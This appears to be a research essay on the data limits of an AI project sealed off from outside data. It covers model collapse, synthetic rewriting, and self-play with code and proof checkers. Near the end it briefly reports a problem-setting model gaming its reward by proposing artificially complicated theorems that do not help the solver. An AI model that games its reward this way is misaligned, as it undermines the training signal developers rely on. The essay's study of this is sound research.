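| Needs grow 2.4 times a year | 1.6 |
| Needs start at 33 trillion tokens | 2.9 |
| Ten useful passes | 3.3 |
| Computation only doubles each year | 4.0 |
| Training learns five times as much from each token | 4.3 |

The most optimistic line depends on the small-scale results holding for the largest models. The line above it may describe a sealed project quite well, since a project without customers would have less to spend on computing power. Its text would last longer, but only because its models would grow more slowly.

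Over a longer period, no developer could rely on repetition alone. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times the computation of the largest in 2025. Under the square-root rule, they would need about 32 times as much text. A developer that started from 33 trillion tokens would need roughly 1,000 trillion, or ten passes over every usable public page. Epoch AI thinks developers can fill the gap with synthetic data, images, video and sound. A sealed project could do the same if it had collected enough images and recordings before it closed.

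### Expert-written tasks

Losing new expert-written tasks would probably hurt a sealed project first, within months. Losing user data would have a more gradual effect, and losing new web text might make little difference for years.

Tasks come first because models outgrow them, and faster progress uses up the supply sooner. Much of the recent improvement in AI has also come from reinforcement learning, as *Pretraining progress is mostly data* points out, so a shortage of tasks would hamper a very productive part of training.

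A task usually costs $200 to $2,000, but in rare cases a complex piece of software engineering costs $20,000, according to the people Barber and Denain interviewed. The environments cost extra. A replica of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack, the office messaging program, can cost around $300,000. Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing power for each task it trains on. A developer that buys a cheap, badly made task can therefore waste more on computing power than it saved on the price.

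These sums are large but affordable. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while a projection put OpenAI's research computing at about $19 billion in 2026. Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that human data cost 3.1 times as much as computation in 2024, but they counted only the final training runs of released models, which leaves out the computing power that companies use for experiments. They also counted all the revenue of data-labelling companies, including some from customers that don't build leading models.

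A one-way closed project could keep buying tasks. It could also stop rivals from training on the same tasks by buying exclusive rights, which cost four to five times as much, according to two founders of environment companies. A sealed project would have to make all its own tasks, because a task that outsiders write is outside data.

The exclusive price gives a rough idea of the cost, since it is what one buyer pays when the seller can't sell the same tasks to others. $1 billion buys between 500,000 and 5 million tasks at the ordinary price, and between 100,000 and 1.25 million at four to five times that price. A project that already spends billions on computing power could afford this.

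Finding and managing the people would be harder. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find and that the main bottleneck is keeping quality up as the number of tasks grows. For example, contractors may hand in work done by a language model. Clients pay the older data companies partly to supervise this work and partly to have people ready to start. A sealed project would have to do all of this with its own staff.

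AI companies are already doing more of this work themselves, which saves them the vendors' margins and hides what they are training for. They also know some subjects, such as AI research, better than any supplier. A sealed project could therefore keep producing good tasks in programming and AI research, but it would do worse in fields where it employs few experts. In finance, for example, OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. A sealed project would also lose the help of software companies, which know their own products best and have begun to form partnerships with AI developers.

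How much this loss matters depends on the project's goal. If the goal is only to build AI that speeds up AI research, the project doesn't need data from bankers.

### Tasks that models make themselves

A sealed project might need fewer experts if its models could write the tasks. Moonshot, a Chinese company, already relies on model-written tasks to some extent. Its report on *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a large-scale system for synthesising data on agent tasks, followed by reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. Third-party notes on *Kimi K3*, a 2026 successor, list task synthesis among the methods used to build it. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the model practised in 51 million sandboxes, small virtual machines cut off from one another.

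That is an enormous amount of practice, but we can't tell from the number of sandboxes how many different tasks there were or who wrote them. A developer can run one human-written task in thousands of sandboxes. Moonshot's example shows that synthetic tasks can contribute to a strong model, but it is weaker evidence that a project could manage with those alone.

The research organisation Forethought, in an essay on data bottlenecks, argues that models will be able to write their own tests, grading guides and environments, mainly because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. The essay defines a "human-quality ceiling" as the level of the best data that developers can easily get from human experts and the things they have built. A company can improve up to that level by hiring better experts, but beyond it every project has to construct better data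 than people can demonstrate, so outside experts are worth less.

If this is right, a project loses most by sealing while its models are still worse than the experts it can no longer hire, and less by sealing later. But this conclusion rests on argument, not measurement, and Forethought itself expects data quality to become harder to improve above the ceiling.

### What users provide

Users give a company a record of what people really ask for and where the model fails them. Hired experts can't easily invent such a record. Barber and Denain report that companies such as Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, can turn these records into training tasks.

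A company with many users may gain less from their data than the volume of text suggests, so a sealed project would lose less by going without it. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 45 trillion tokens a year, which is more than any of the pretraining datasets above. But the models wrote those words, and users' own contributions are probably much shorter. Companies also can't train on everything users write. Forethought observes that the most successful sales pitch to business customers is a promise never to train on their data.

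A sealed project would still have data from its own employees' work with internal models. That data would cover programming and research well but most other work badly, and the gap would widen slowly as the project's tasks drifted away from what outsiders need. The gap might not matter much until the project tried to use its lead.

At that stage it could matter a great deal. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in one occupation recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, an AI could learn from about 300 years of experience in that job. An open company could arrange this for one occupation after another. A sealed project could have the best AI researcher in the world and still lack the records needed to teach an AI accountancy or factory work. It would have to reopen, at least to incoming data, or develop AI that learns a job from far fewer examples.

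### New text and code

New text is the largest flow of human data by volume, but it adds little to the text that already exists. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web grows by between 0% and 10% a year, and Kim and colleagues use a figure of 3%.

In the example above, a sealed project with 60 trillion tokens ran out after two years. A rival that started with the same stock and added 3% a year would last about one month longer, and one that added 10% a year would last only about four months longer. The sealed project could not make up this difference by paying people to write, but the difference is so small that it would hardly need to. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. A thousand people would produce 7 billion words, a negligible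 addition to 60 trillion tokens.

The content of new text matters more than the amount. New text covers recent events, programming tools and research that a model can't learn about from an old copy of the web. A project that works mainly with its own software could do without the news and the new tools for some time, but not without the research.

Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of explanations, discussions and programs that use it, not just from the original paper. When a project invents a method and keeps it secret, no outside community writes that material. Forethought calls the resulting handicap a paradigm tax, and expects AI companies to respond by generating many examples themselves. A one-way closed project would face this handicap with its own secret methods, and a sealed project would also lack outside explanations of every method published after it closed.

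Running out of public text would affect every developer. Rivals draw on the same web, and a sealed project would reach the limit only slightly before them, so the shortage by itself would not decide who leads. Private text could affect the lead, since social platforms and messaging services each hold something like 1,000 trillion tokens. But several companies control that text, much of it is low quality, and using it would violate its writers' privacy.

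A better way of learning from scarce text could matter more. If the amount of text needed for training doubles each year, a method that lets a model learn five times as much from each token would cover more than two years of that growth. A leading project that found such a method and kept it secret would gain more from it once everyone had run short of text.

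## Does a model get worse or better when trained on text it wrote itself?

A model gets worse if its own output replaces the human text it learned from. If the project keeps the human text and adds model-written text to it, the damage is limited, and careful use of the added text can produce a better model. An isolated project can do this because it still has everything it collected before it closed. It is harder to say how much it would gain, because most experiments that found large gains took the extra text from a stronger model than the one being trained, and a project in the lead has no stronger model to use.

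### How a chain of models collapses

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) is the best-known account of the danger of training models on model-written text. It describes a chain of models in which the first learns from human data and each later one learns from the output of the one before. Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety along the chain.

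When a model is trained on its own text, rare facts and words disappear first. If a fact appears in one sentence out of a million, even a model that learns every frequency perfectly has a 37% chance of leaving it out of a million sentences it writes. A model trained only on those sentences can't learn the fact. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) gives a formula under which a word that appeared once in the original data has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations, while a word that appeared 20 times has a 97% chance. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, common cases disappear too, until the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

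Besides chance omissions, errors can arise because a model is too simple for its data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, or because training stops short of the best fit the model could reach. Errors from earlier generations carry over, and each new generation adds more.

To test this on language, Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. The model then generated a replacement for the whole set by taking each stretch of 64 tokens and writing the next 64. The researchers trained the next model on the replacement and repeated the process for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text. It was 34 after training on the real articles, and training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation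 continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when the researchers included a random 10% of the original data in each generation's training set, performance fell only slightly.

This experiment probably exaggerates how fast text degrades, because the researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so leaves out unusual ones. A project that wanted variety would let its model choose less likely words more often.

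### A bell curve that learns from itself

A model with only two parameters shows how fast collapse can go. A bell curve has a mean, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures its spread. Draw n numbers from the curve, take their average, x̄, and fit a new curve whose variance is the average squared distance from x̄. These distances come out slightly too small, because x̄ sits in the middle of the sample instead of at the true mean:

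Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)²

On average, the first term on the right equals nσ² and the second equals σ², which leaves (n − 1)σ². Dividing by n gives

expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × σ²

If every new curve learns only from the previous curve's output, then after k generations

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^k × σ²

With n = 100, an average of about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations. A few runs with unusually high variance raise that average, and only about 13% is left in a typical run.

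Statisticians usually correct the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The average variance over many runs then stays the same, but Suresh and colleagues prove that the variance within a run still shrinks to zero. This happens because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and losses outweigh gains of the same size. For example, a fall of 50% followed by a rise of 50% leaves 75% of the original variance. With the correction, a typical run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations, while rare runs with very large variances keep the average up. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore warns that an average over many runs can hide a loss of variety that happens in nearly all of them.

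Collapse takes roughly as many generations as there are numbers in each generation's sample, so larger samples slow it down. With a million numbers per generation, 100 generations would remove about 0.01% of the expected variance. A leading project trains on trillions of tokens and might go through a dozen generations in a few years, so chance omissions alone would do little harm, except to the model's knowledge of facts that are very rare in its data.

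Real models can lose variety much sooner, though. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) found this with image generators. They started from up to 32,768 small photographs and trained each new model only on the previous one's images. The early models generated new pictures, but within several generations the models could only copy their training images. The images had bunched into tight clusters, but their overall spread had hardly changed, so a measure like the variance of the bell curve would have shown little of this loss.

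### Keeping the original data

All these chains discard the human data after the first generation, which no project has to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with adding each generation's output to the original data and all earlier output.

In one study, researchers trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on a set of simple children's stories, then had each model write a new set of the same size to train the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on real stories rose with each generation. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. A model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules showed the same pattern, with error roughly constant over eight generations when the old data was kept. For a model that generates faces, keeping the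 old data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared from its pictures.

Growing datasets might explain the difference, so the researchers also tried replacing the old stories with larger and larger sets of new ones. The models still got worse, but more slowly. So the protection came from the original data, at least in these small tests.

The researchers also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let E be the error of the first model, which learns from real data. If each generation's data replaces the last, the nth model has an error of n × E. If the data accumulates, its error is

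E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. Its terms shrink quickly because the dataset from generation i makes up only 1/i of the total when it is added, so its noise has only 1/i of its full effect, which becomes 1/i² when squared.

| Training data | Error of the 10th model | Error of the 100th model |
|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 10 E | 100 E |
| Latest output only, in ever larger amounts | about 2.9 E | about 5.2 E |
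| Original data plus all output so far | 1.55 E | 1.63 E |

Even in the last row, every later model is worse than the first. The proof shows that a project can limit the damage from training on its own output, but in this setting it would do better to keep the first model.

### Mixtures that stop improving

A less reassuring result concerns mixtures of human and synthetic data. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, use the word "collapse" for a different problem, which is that extra data stops making a model better. They keep the synthetic share of the data fixed at p while the total amount grows. For a simple form of linear regression, with plenty of data, they find

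error ≈ σ² × d/n + p² × c²

Here σ² is the noise in the data, d is the number of parameters, n is the number of examples, and c² measures how far the synthetic data departs from the real pattern. More examples shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged. If even 1% of the data is synthetic, the error cannot fall to zero.

Such a small share of poor synthetic data does less harm than the word "collapse" suggests, because it matters only to a model that is already very accurate. With p at 1%, the second term is one ten-thousandth of c². If c² equals σ², the first term doesn't fall to that level until the model has 10,000 examples per parameter. With p at 10% it takes only 100 examples per parameter, and with p at 50% only four, so a large share does real harm.

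A sealed project would find it hard to keep the synthetic share small, because its human data does not grow as the formula assumes. If it has 60 trillion human tokens, adding 60 trillion synthetic ones puts the floor under its error at 25% of c², and adding 540 trillion puts it at 81%. But c² could fall over time, because the project can replace its old synthetic text whenever it has a better model to write with.

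Experiments on language models have found less harm than the theory predicts. Dohmatob and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on mixtures of simple stories and a similar model's imitations of them. Moderate amounts of imitation slowed improvement. The researchers expected improvement to stop eventually but did not observe this. In another test that used only imitations, larger models did better than smaller ones at first but worse after about 30 billion tokens of training. This could be a problem for a leading project, which would want to train very large models, but the largest model in the test had only 204 million parameters.

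These findings are compatible with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because an error can stay below a fixed limit from one generation to the next and also stop falling as the amount of data grows.

### Weighting and filtering

One remedy is to give human data more weight in training. In the setting Dohmatob and colleagues study, the best weight for synthetic data falls towards zero as the total amount of data grows, so this remedy helps only by getting rid of the synthetic data.

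Weighting works better for a project that still receives human data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) considers a model that learns each round from a new batch of real data and the previous model's output, but no longer has the earlier real data. When the two sources are equal in size, the best weight for the real data is about 0.62, the inverse of the golden ratio. In the simplest case, estimating an average, this weight reduces the long-run error to 62% of the error from using the new batch alone, compared with 67% for equal weights.

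The improvement is possible because the previous model's output retains some of the information in earlier batches. A project that keeps its old data doesn't need that output to preserve the information. The golden ratio is therefore useful advice for a company that must delete its users' data after a time, but not for a sealed project.

Filtering is more promising, and a sealed project has an advantage in doing it. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists identifying synthetic content among the remedies for collapse. A company that keeps collecting web pages has to guess which ones a model wrote, whereas a sealed project can label everything its own models write. Its copy of the web would contain some AI-written pages, since many people were already publishing them before December 2026, but no more would be added.

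A project can also check synthetic text before training on it. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are right, and that a checker accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 93% of the accepted answers are right. The model can learn from this set because the checker adds a fairly reliable judgement of which answers to trust, which the model lacked. Such checks are easy in mathematics and programming, where a computer can do much of the work, but nobody has an equally good checker for history or literary criticism. Dohmatob and colleagues wrote in 2024 that rigorous studies of how well filtering prevents collapse were still lacking.

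A filter that keeps mostly typical answers can do harm, because it removes the rare cases most at risk of being lost. Selecting for variety avoids this. When Shi and colleagues chose training images that differed more from one another, their models took longer to start copying those images.

A sealed project would therefore be in a much better position than the chains of models in the collapse experiments. It would keep its human text, label its synthetic text, throw out the worst of it and replace the rest whenever it had a better model. It could also stop adding synthetic text if its models got worse. Serious collapse would require a fault that its tests missed, such as a slow loss of rare knowledge that few test questions cover.

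### What rewriting adds

In the mathematical examples above, a model can avoid harm from training on its own output but cannot benefit from it. A bell curve's mean and variance already capture everything useful in a sample, so data drawn from the curve can add only noise. A language model, however, learns only part of what a text has to offer on the first pass, which is why repeated passes and ensembles improve results without new text. Seeing the same content in another form could help for the same reason.

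The simplest way to do this is to have a model rewrite web pages, for example in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. *It's All Training* (2026), a study from the AI company Pleias and several universities, reports earlier findings that a model memorises facts better from rewritten pages than from exact repeats. Several developers, including Moonshot and Nvidia, have trained recent models on rewritten text.

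*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of model-written text by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. It compared ordinary web text, web text rewritten by a model, and "textbooks" that a model wrote from scratch around keywords. At larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary text alone.

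Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on ordinary text. Training on textbooks alone was clearly worse, but a mixture with one-third textbooks did better than web text alone after about 20 billion tokens. The best share of rewritten text depended on model and dataset size but tended towards 30%.

If that share applied exactly to a sealed project with 60 trillion human tokens, the project could add only about 30 trillion synthetic ones. If its need for text doubled every year, those extra tokens would cover seven months of growth. But if the speed-up also applied, the project would need far less text in the first place.

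The saving is probably smaller at the frontier. The ordinary text in this study was unfiltered, so rewriting did some of the cleaning that leading developers already do in other ways. When Kang and colleagues extended their results to larger models, a high share of synthetic text became less attractive, and the benefit of textbooks appeared to shrink. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model also wrote all the synthetic text, so every model trained in the study learned from a larger one.

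Developers do go beyond 30%, as Arcee did with Trinity Large. Microsoft went further with an early version of Phi, which it trained mostly on synthetic textbooks, but it brought back selected web pages for later versions.

### Text from a stronger model and a model's own text

*It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens built mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The source passages contain about 80 million tokens, so the researchers expanded them roughly a thousandfold.

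They did this with two specialised models. One writes questions about a passage, and the other answers them using that passage and a related one, writing out its reasoning. To keep the questions varied, the researchers set the type, difficulty, language and intended reader at random. When they instead varied the instructions to one large model, its questions soon sounded alike. They also made 20% of the questions call for a correction, a refusal or an uncertain answer, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to answer everything. For arithmetic, they changed the numbers in existing problems and used a program to work out the new solutions.

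The researchers then trained three 600-million-parameter models with nearly equal computation. One learned from SYNTH, one from about 17 passes over English Wikipedia, and one from educational documents. The SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 points higher than the other two on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open questions. Some of this gap is due to format, since SYNTH, like the tests, consists largely of questions and answers. The researchers reduced that advantage by giving the other models extra training on conversations and test questions.

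The main reservation for a leading project is that SYNTH was made with the help of stronger models. A frontier model wrote the examples used to train the two specialised models, and the question writer was built on a Google model with 12 billion parameters, 20 times as many as the model trained on its questions. The result shows how much a small model can learn from text that stronger models have prepared well, but not that a model can prepare such text for itself.

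Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* that text from a stronger teacher model can be up to seven times as effective as real data, but that the gains level off quickly as the student approaches the teacher's ability. A project that is catching up can gain a lot this way, but a leader has only its own models as teachers.

Rewriting may not need a strong teacher, however. Kang and colleagues found that making the rewriting model larger than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably improve the training text, and *It's All Training* cites similar results above about 3 billion. This suggests that rewriting is a fairly easy skill that any leading model already has. But the student models in Kang and colleagues' study were small, and a very large model may already have learned most of what it could learn from a rewritten page.

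Yang and colleagues ran the experiment closest to an isolated project's situation, because no outside model wrote any of the text. Their method has three steps.

1. Find pairs of related documents in the training data, such as a research paper and a program that implements it.
2. Take a model that has already learned from the data, and train it to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
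3. Give this model documents from the whole collection, have it write a related one for each, and train a new model on the old and new documents together.

In the larger of two tests, the researchers trained three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens each. Two versions had only 50 billion tokens of real text. One of these repeated the text 20 times, and the other used the new method. The third version could draw on 20 times as much real text. The new method consistently beat repetition and achieved what the researchers call a significant fraction of the gain from having the additional text. When writing new documents, the model tended to pick out a central idea and write something different about it, rather than just paraphrase.

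This is the best evidence that a model can benefit from text it wrote, but the comparison may overstate the benefit. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' rule, 20 passes over a text are worth about 12 times as much as one. Chai and Xiong's later results suggest that 20 passes can be too many for a model of this size. The model trained on repeated data may therefore have been easier to beat than one trained with fewer passes and stronger safeguards against overfitting. Yang and colleagues also matched the models by number of training tokens, but did not count the computing power needed to write the new documents.

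It is also unclear how many times a project could repeat the process, since the researchers did it only once. A second round would start from a better model but use the same real documents, and the first round might have used up most of the easy connections between them.

### Can processing data create information?

A theorem called the data processing inequality seems to rule out any benefit from self-written text. Let W be some fact about the world, X the data a project has collected, and Y anything it produces from X without looking at the world again. Then

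I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The synthetic text Y can't reveal more about W than the human text X did. He and colleagues make the same point about collapse. If all synthetic samples come from one fixed batch of real data, they can never contain more information than that batch.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, reply that the theorem ignores how hard information is to extract. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out the best chess moves from the rules alone. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules and became better than any human player, and its parameters take up far more space than the rules do, but by the theorem's standard it learned almost nothing.

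They propose a measure of what a learner with limited computing power can get from data. Consider every program that can predict the data within a set amount of time, and add up

total length = length of the program + length of the data once the program has predicted what it can

Epiplexity is the length of the program that makes this total as small as possible. It measures the structure in the data, while the second part of the total measures what still looks random. A string of random digits has almost no epiplexity because no program predicts it better than guessing. The string 010101… also has almost none, because a very short program predicts it perfectly. Data has high epiplexity when a long program predicts it much better than a short one can.

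Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to show that computation can create such structure. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, that changes step by step under a fixed rule that looks only at a cell and its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps from random starting rows and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With one rule, the models quickly learned all there was to learn. With another, they made no progress, because the outcome was effectively random to them. With the third, they kept improving with more computing power. The programs for all three rules are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, but only the third produced a lot of structure to learn.

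Rearranging data can also help. The same researchers wrote out a large set of chess games in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Both versions contain the same information. The second was harder to predict, but models learned more structure from it, presumably because they had to infer how a position could have come about.

Based on results like these, Finzi and colleagues advise preferring transformations that are hard to undo when making synthetic data. A close paraphrase is probably too easy to undo. Working out the consequences of a theory, or writing a program from a description, seems more likely to qualify.

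The theorem and the reply are both correct, but they apply to different kinds of knowledge. Rewriting its archive cannot give a sealed project a rival's discovery from last month, or a measurement that nobody in the archive had made. But computation can help a model learn consequences of the archive that nobody has worked out and connections that nobody has noticed. Mathematics consists largely of such consequences. It is not yet known how much of this hidden structure would be useful. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task, and cellular automata have little in common with web pages. The experiment by Yang and colleagues is more relevant because its models improved on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning.

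The theorem also stops applying as soon as a project makes new observations. Each time the project trains a model and measures the result, it learns something that was not in its archive, and it can do this on its own computers. A sealed project could therefore keep learning about AI while learning nothing new about medicine or other companies' products.

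## How far can self-play and automatic checking replace human teachers?

Self-play can replace human teachers where a computer can check the answers, as in Go, programming and formal mathematics. It is less reliable for tasks such as writing or giving advice, where nobody has an equally good check. The language models that have gained from it learned from human text first. So far it has replaced some of the people who write and mark problems, but it has not replaced the human-written text on the web. It would still help an isolated project, which would have its existing copy of the web but could no longer buy problems from outside.

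### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a program that became arguably the strongest Go player in history without studying any human games. It began with a neural network that knew nothing about Go and played at random. Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe its training loop in *AlphaGo Zero*.

1. The program plays against itself, choosing each move by combining the network's judgement with a search through possible continuations.
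2. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves in those games and the eventual winner.
3. The improved network goes back into the search, which makes the program stronger, and the next games are better.

After three days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten 18-time world champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it was stronger than AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie.

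Go suits this loop unusually well. By looking ahead, the program finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network always has a slightly better player to imitate. The rules determine who won, which exposes mistaken judgements. The opponent is always at the right level because it is the same program. Every game also has a winner to learn from, even when both sides play at random.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the argument with Hanson. As he understood Hanson, centuries of accumulated human knowledge should prevent sudden jumps in AI, and a single lab should not get far ahead of a market in which many companies develop specialised components. Yet AlphaGo Zero discarded all human knowledge of Go and played better without it. Within about two years, Go programs had also gone from never seriously threatening a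 professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against such speed.

He expected the objection that Go is a closed system, with no facts about the outside world to learn. He answered that people had also needed centuries to learn Go, and he doubted that a system that could overtake them in three days would be slow to learn everything else they knew.

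Hanson replied that the question was whether one system could outperform the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science had already produced many simple tools that beat people at narrow tasks, such as sorting lists, and AlphaGo Zero was another. Most real problems take complicated combinations of such tools. He conceded that neither view was easy to disprove, and suggested looking at how complex the most capable broad systems are.

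By that test, each man was partly right, since large language models have a fairly simple design but gained their broad abilities by learning from human text. AlphaGo Zero could learn without human knowledge because the rules of Go determine which moves are good, and no set of rules does that for decisions in medicine or business.

DeepMind also used outside research to build AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), the paper on the program, rules out human data and guidance about Go, but not knowledge of AI. Yudkowsky himself suggested that DeepMind's advantage might lie in its skill at using existing ideas, such as residual networks, a design published by Microsoft researchers. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that a project can manage without human players, but much weaker evidence that it can do so without other AI researchers.

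### Self-play for language models

A language model that practises programming or mathematics needs a source of problems and a way to mark its answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model set and solve the problems, and marked its answers by running code.

Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output, and the model has to work out whichever one is missing. For example, the program might double a number and add one.

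- Given the program and the input 3, the model must predict the output, 7.
- Given the program and the output 7, it must find an input that produces it.
- Given examples of inputs and outputs, it must write the program. The system holds back half of the examples to test whether the program really works.

Python, a programming language, runs each proposed program to find the true output. It rejects programs that crash, use risky packages or give different results when run twice. The model then attempts the tasks, and Python marks the attempts. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the model's reward for proposing the task is

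reward = 1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1

reward = 0, if s is exactly 0 or 1

The model receives a reward of 0.875 for proposing a task that it solves in one attempt out of eight, and 0.125 for one that it solves in seven. It receives nothing for tasks that it always or never solves because, as with purchased RL environments, the model learns nothing when all its attempts turn out alike. As the model improves, it has to propose harder tasks to keep earning rewards.

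Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. They then tested the models on standard coding and mathematics problems that people had written.

| Starting model | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |
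| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter coder scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems, which used 57,000 of them. The coder's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it practiced only on tasks about code.

These gains depend on what the models had already learned. All of them had been pretrained on human text and code, so "zero data" describes only the last stage of training. Llama gained less from self-play than from about 8,500 human-selected mathematics problems, which raised its score to 20.5. Alibaba's own instruction-trained version of its general 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.7, so ordinary training may also provide much of the coder's improvement. The most encouraging result for a leading project is that larger models gained more.

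### Why the gains run out

Code execution can check answers to only some kinds of problem. In R-Zero, another method from 2025, a Challenger writes questions, a Solver answers each one many times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. The Challenger gets the highest reward when half of the Solver's answers match the most common one, since such questions should be hard but not impossible for the Solver.

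R-Zero helps at first, then stops. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) report that it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 42.6 to 49.1. After about three iterations, its scores typically levelled off or fell back towards those of the starting model. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and declined from round 9.

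One cause is that majority voting often marks wrong answers as correct when questions are near the limit of the Solver's ability, and the Challenger looks for those questions. *AERO* (2026) found that by the last of five rounds of self-play, majority voting picked the right answer only 35% of the time, so on about two-thirds of the questions the Solver would have been rewarded for a wrong answer.

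Another cause is repetition that the usual measures miss. R-Zero penalises questions that use similar words, but only within the current batch. Li and colleagues found that the Challenger returned to old questions in later iterations and presented the same problem with different surface details. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits may need the same reasoning as one about cars and wheels. The repetition penalty fell even though actual repetition rose. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also reports that the variety of the problem-setter's questions stagnates early and that standard word-level measures don't show it.

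Wang and colleagues tried to measure directly how much new material each round contains. They train a small language model on the previous round's questions and answers, then compare how badly it predicts the two rounds:

gain = average surprise at the new round − average surprise at the previous round

If the small model fits the previous round perfectly, this equals

gain = KL(new ‖ previous) + H(new) − H(previous)

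where KL measures how far the new round's text differs from the old, and H measures how unpredictable each round's text is. In their run the gain fell to zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. They propose stopping once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds.

This is a useful alarm, but it can miss a round of nonsense, because random text is also hard to predict and would count as a large gain. And stopping in time only preserves what the model has learned, without giving the project anything new to learn from.

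Better problem-setting helps more. R-Diverse, Li and colleagues' method, records past questions and turns each one into a short program so that it can compare the reasoning required instead of the wording. It also mixes old questions into each new round. With these changes, the average mathematics score was still improving after five iterations and reached 52.6. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a simpler approach, which returns a few human examples to the loop. A sealed project could use either method, since it would have plenty of stored human examples.

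### What a proof checker allows

In formal mathematics the marking problem disappears. Lean is a language for writing proofs in which a computer checks every step, so neither a majority of wrong answers nor a persuasive argument can get a false proof accepted. A model can therefore make many attempts and keep whichever one works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

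1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that proves a theorem in 1% of its attempts has a 99% chance of proving it within 500 attempts. An automatic checker can find the correct proof among the failures, and the model can then train on it. Without a checker, the project would have 500 answers and no good way to choose between them.

But even a perfect checker doesn't show which theorems are worth proving. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found that over long runs the model setting the problems learns to earn its reward with artificially complicated theorems that don't help the solver improve. They added a third role, the Guide, in which the same language model scores each new problem on how natural it is and how relevant to a set of target problems not yet solved.

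With the Guide, self-play took fewer than 80 rounds to surpass the level where the best ordinary RL method tested would have levelled off. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters solved more problems than one with 671 billion. The larger model had only four attempts at each problem, and the smaller one had trained specifically for this kind of work. Even so, this is strong evidence that practice with a verifier can make up for a large difference in model size.

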